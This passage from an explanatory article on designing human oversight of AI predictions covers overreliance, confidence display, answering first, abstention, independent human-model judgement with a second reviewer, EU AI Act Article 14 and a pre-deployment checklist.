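In a second experiment, participants saw Shapley values instead of the model's confidence. They did not follow confident predictions more often than doubtful ones, but this is weak evidence because there were only nine participants.

Showing the model's confidence takes little work once the developers have checked its calibration on data like the users' own. It does not protect users when the model is confidently wrong, which may happen when a model that relies on hospital tags is used at a new hospital.

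### Have people answer before they see the prediction

People who have already worked out an answer can compare the prediction with it. In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting a badly wrong price, but not when they had first made their own estimates. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied several "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept a prediction. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A team that chooses a design by user satisfaction may therefore reject the most effective one.

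The other drawback is that people stick to their first answer when it is wrong. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with abstract puzzles, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the model by about 42%. If students with a confidence of 2 switched half the time, those with a confidence of 4 would switch about a quarter of the time. The researchers had told the students that the model was right about 76% of the time, but the students were right only about half the time even after seeing its answers. Answering first therefore suits tasks that people do well, since it mostly preserves their mistakes on tasks they do badly.

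### Keep "I don't know" as a possible answer

A doctor who is unsure can order another test or ask a colleague, but seeing a prediction may make people less likely to admit that they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports this effect in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, while people who could ask for an AI's answer declined 3%.

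The researchers chose questions so that the advice would be wrong, and in this experiment they showed only wrong answers that a language model had produced earlier. The results therefore don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. Someone who has found chatbots reliable could reasonably have trusted these answers. Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" responses as much. With such advice, answering more questions may be sensible.

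The wrong advice must have led some people to give up answers that they would otherwise have got right. When people weren't paid for accuracy, those with access to AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

Small payments helped a little. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Paid participants without AI declined 39% of the questions and got 27% right, losing about 4 cents on average over the six questions. Those with AI declined 7%, got 14% right and lost about 39 cents. They still did better than unpaid participants with AI, who declined 1% and got 7% right.

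A team can offer "unsure" or "refer to a colleague" as a full answer and ask people for their answer before showing them the prediction. The team will then have a record of which cases people found doubtful, even if the prediction later makes them feel certain. This will also lead to more referrals, some of them unnecessary.

### Make the prediction cheaper to check than the task

People may accept a prediction because checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea with mazes. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the reward for a right answer all affected how often people accepted wrong answers. On this account, overreliance is partly a response to effort and reward, which a designer can change.

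Suppose that 15% of a lender's predictions are wrong, each mistake costs £60 and a loan officer's time costs £1 a minute. Checking a prediction can then save at most £9 on average. Reassessing the whole file takes 20 minutes, so it costs more than it saves. Comparing one decisive entry with the original document takes two minutes, which is worthwhile if it catches more than 22% of the mistakes. An explanation makes this shorter check possible if it directs the officer to that entry and links to the document, but a list of ten weighted features leaves the officer with almost the whole file to read.

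Developers have to find out what decides a case and connect it to evidence. For some predictions that evidence doesn't exist; no document shows whether a borrower will repay, for example.

### Withhold predictions that are probably no better than the user's own

A model can also abstain from predicting when its confidence is below a chosen level, so that a doubtful prediction doesn't influence the user's decision. In the beer-review experiment, abstaining on the half of the reviews where the classifier was less confident would have removed all but one of its wrong predictions.

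Withholding a model's least confident predictions improves decisions only if people do better on those cases without the predictions than with them. If the model is right in 60% of 200 such cases, it makes 80 mistakes. People working alone would make 50 mistakes if they were right 75% of the time, but 90 if they were right 55% of the time. In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants were less accurate than the model even where it was least confident, so replacing its least confident predictions with their answers would have lowered accuracy.

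The confidence level below which a model should abstain depends on the users as well as the model. A team can find this level by having people decide past cases without the model's help and comparing their accuracy with the model's in each band of confidence. Abstention gives staff more work, mostly on hard cases, and it doesn't catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

### Let people learn how cases turned out

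Showing users the outcome of each case might teach them which predictions to doubt, and a reanalysis of earlier experiments suggests that explanations help only people who get this feedback. But in the income experiment, all participants got feedback throughout, and only those who also saw the model's confidence learned to follow the model more often when it was likely to be right. Users may learn more from a count of right and wrong predictions for each type of case than from single outcomes they have to remember.

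If outcomes take years to arrive, staff can practise on closed cases. The practice set should contain enough of the model's mistakes for staff to learn what they look like. If the model is right 95% of the time, 20 randomly chosen cases would contain only one mistake on average. Staff should know that the set contains extra mistakes, or they may think the model is worse than it is.

### Have the person and the model judge separately

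In all the arrangements so far, someone has to decide how closely to follow the model. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses a procedure that avoids that decision. A person and a model judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without having seen the model's answer.

For a choice between two answers, let p_H be the probability that a person is right and p_M the probability that the model is right. If all errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

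accuracy = p_M · p_H + d · p_H

When a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the model, the final decision is right with probability p_H · p_M + d · p_H. Here p_H and p_M are the probabilities that a person and the model are right, and d = p_H + p_M − 2 · p_H · p_M is the probability that the first person and the model disagree, assuming two possible answers and independent errors. The first term covers cases in which both are right, and the second covers disagreements that the second person settles correctly. If people are right 80% of the time and the model 85%, both are right in 68% of cases and they disagree in 29%. The second person settles 80% of those disagreements correctly, adding 23.2 points for a total of 91.2%. A majority vote of three people would be right only 89.6% of the time and require more work.

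Errors are rarely independent, because some cases, such as a blurred X-ray, are hard for everyone. Cohen's κ measures how much more often two judges agree than they would by chance, given each one's accuracy. It is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges who always agree. The next table applies the paper's formula for correlated judgements to the same example, with the same κ between the first person and the model as between the two people.

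| κ | First person and model both wrong | Second person needed | Second person right when needed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 29.0% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| 0.3 | 7.4% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 86.0% |
| 0.5 | 10.3% | 14.5% | 56.4% | 83.4% |

Shared errors make the procedure less accurate in two ways. The first person and the model agree on more wrong answers, which nobody reviews, and the second person is more likely to repeat the first person's mistake. At a κ of 0.5, the procedure is less accurate than the model alone.

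Real data look more like the lower rows. On six datasets, covering skin cancer, faked videos, rearrest and political forecasts, the procedure was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the model alone was more accurate than the procedure on all six. The procedure is therefore mainly useful where a person has to approve each decision, or where nobody trusts the model enough to let it act alone.

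### What separate judgement gains and what it lets through

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this procedure with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the prediction and decides. It used data from ten earlier experiments with 1,229 people, including dermatologists and endoscopists, to calculate what would have happened if those who worked without AI had followed the procedure. The procedure was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 4.5 points overall. Part of this advantage comes from extra labour, since the procedure needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, while the advised person worked alone.

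The procedure also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with people who had explanations or similar help, but ten of these are weak evidence for it. In three, the people judging hotel reviews saw highlights or examples but never the model's prediction. In seven others, all from the beer and book reviews, the 95% interval for the difference included zero. In the remaining comparison, which is the most relevant to hospitals, dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer no better with explained advice than with plain advice, while the procedure was about 3 points more accurate.

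The procedure did worse in three comparisons, all with people who saw the model's prediction for the hotel reviews. People alone did little better than chance on those reviews, so the second person was nearly guessing. The formula gives the procedure an accuracy of 69.6%, while people who saw the prediction with highlighted words were 72.5% accurate.

For a team that wants to catch wrong predictions, the most important result is how each arrangement settled disagreements.

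| When the person and the model disagreed | Advised person | Second person judging separately |
|---|---|---|
| Model right: chose its answer | 34% | 71% |
| Model wrong: rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

Separate judgement thus catches fewer of the model's mistakes, but it is more accurate overall because the models were right 77% of the time and advised people often kept their own wrong answers. In the worked example, people who responded to advice at the rates in the table would be right 83.4% of the time if errors were independent and 82.4% of the time at a κ of 0.5, both lower than with separate judgement. The advised person may still be the better choice if following a wrong prediction does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

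The results also depend on who the second person is. People from the least accurate third gained 17 points over ordinary advice when someone from the most accurate third settled their disagreements. When the second person came from the least accurate third, everyone did slightly worse than with ordinary advice. A clinic could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and call a senior doctor only for disagreements.

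A team can also choose which mistakes to avoid by changing the model's cut-off. At one extreme, the model flags every patient as ill, so a patient goes untreated only if two doctors both find no disease. If each doctor is right about 80% of patients, ill or healthy, and their errors are independent, they miss 4% of ill patients but treat 36% of healthy ones. At the other extreme, the model flags nobody, so they treat a patient only if both find disease. They then miss 36% of ill patients and treat 4% of healthy ones. Cut-offs between these extremes give intermediate results.

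### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, with possible exceptions for police, migration and border authorities. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such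 as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), which gives the dates as amended in July 2026. The requirement on automation bias is modest, since a warning doesn't help a loan officer tell which predictions are wrong.

### A checklist before users see predictions

1. Collect recent cases with known outcomes that the developers did not use for training. Have the future users decide them without the model, and record the time each case takes.
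2. Compare the users' accuracy with the model's, overall and in each band of the model's confidence. Count how often both are wrong about the same case. The same cases can serve to estimate the value of an explanation beforehand.
3. If the model is better in every band and users have no information that it lacks, ask whether a person should decide each case at all. If the law or the risk of rare disasters requires one, write down which mistakes that person is there to catch.
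4. Put a cost on each kind of mistake, and set the threshold for acting accordingly.
5. Check the model's calibration on these cases. If it is good, show the probability as a frequency, such as "right 7 times out of 10 in similar cases".
6. Decide between advice and separate judgement. Separate judgement needs users who are clearly better than chance, errors that the users and the model seldom share, and a second person for perhaps a third of the cases. Prefer advice if wrong predictions are much more harmful than missed right ones.
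7. If users will get advice, record their own answer first and include "unsure" among the options. Withhold predictions only in the bands where users did better without them.
8. Add an explanation only if it leads to a check that users can finish in much less time than the task itself. Time a few users to make sure.
9. Let users practise on closed cases with known outcomes, including enough of the model's mistakes to learn from.
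10. Run a trial that randomly assigns users to the new arrangement or the simplest alternative. Report how many right predictions they followed, how many wrong ones they overrode, and the time they took. Do not choose by satisfaction ratings.
11. After launch, keep having people judge a random sample of cases without the prediction. If the model gets worse or the users lose their skill, this sample will show it.
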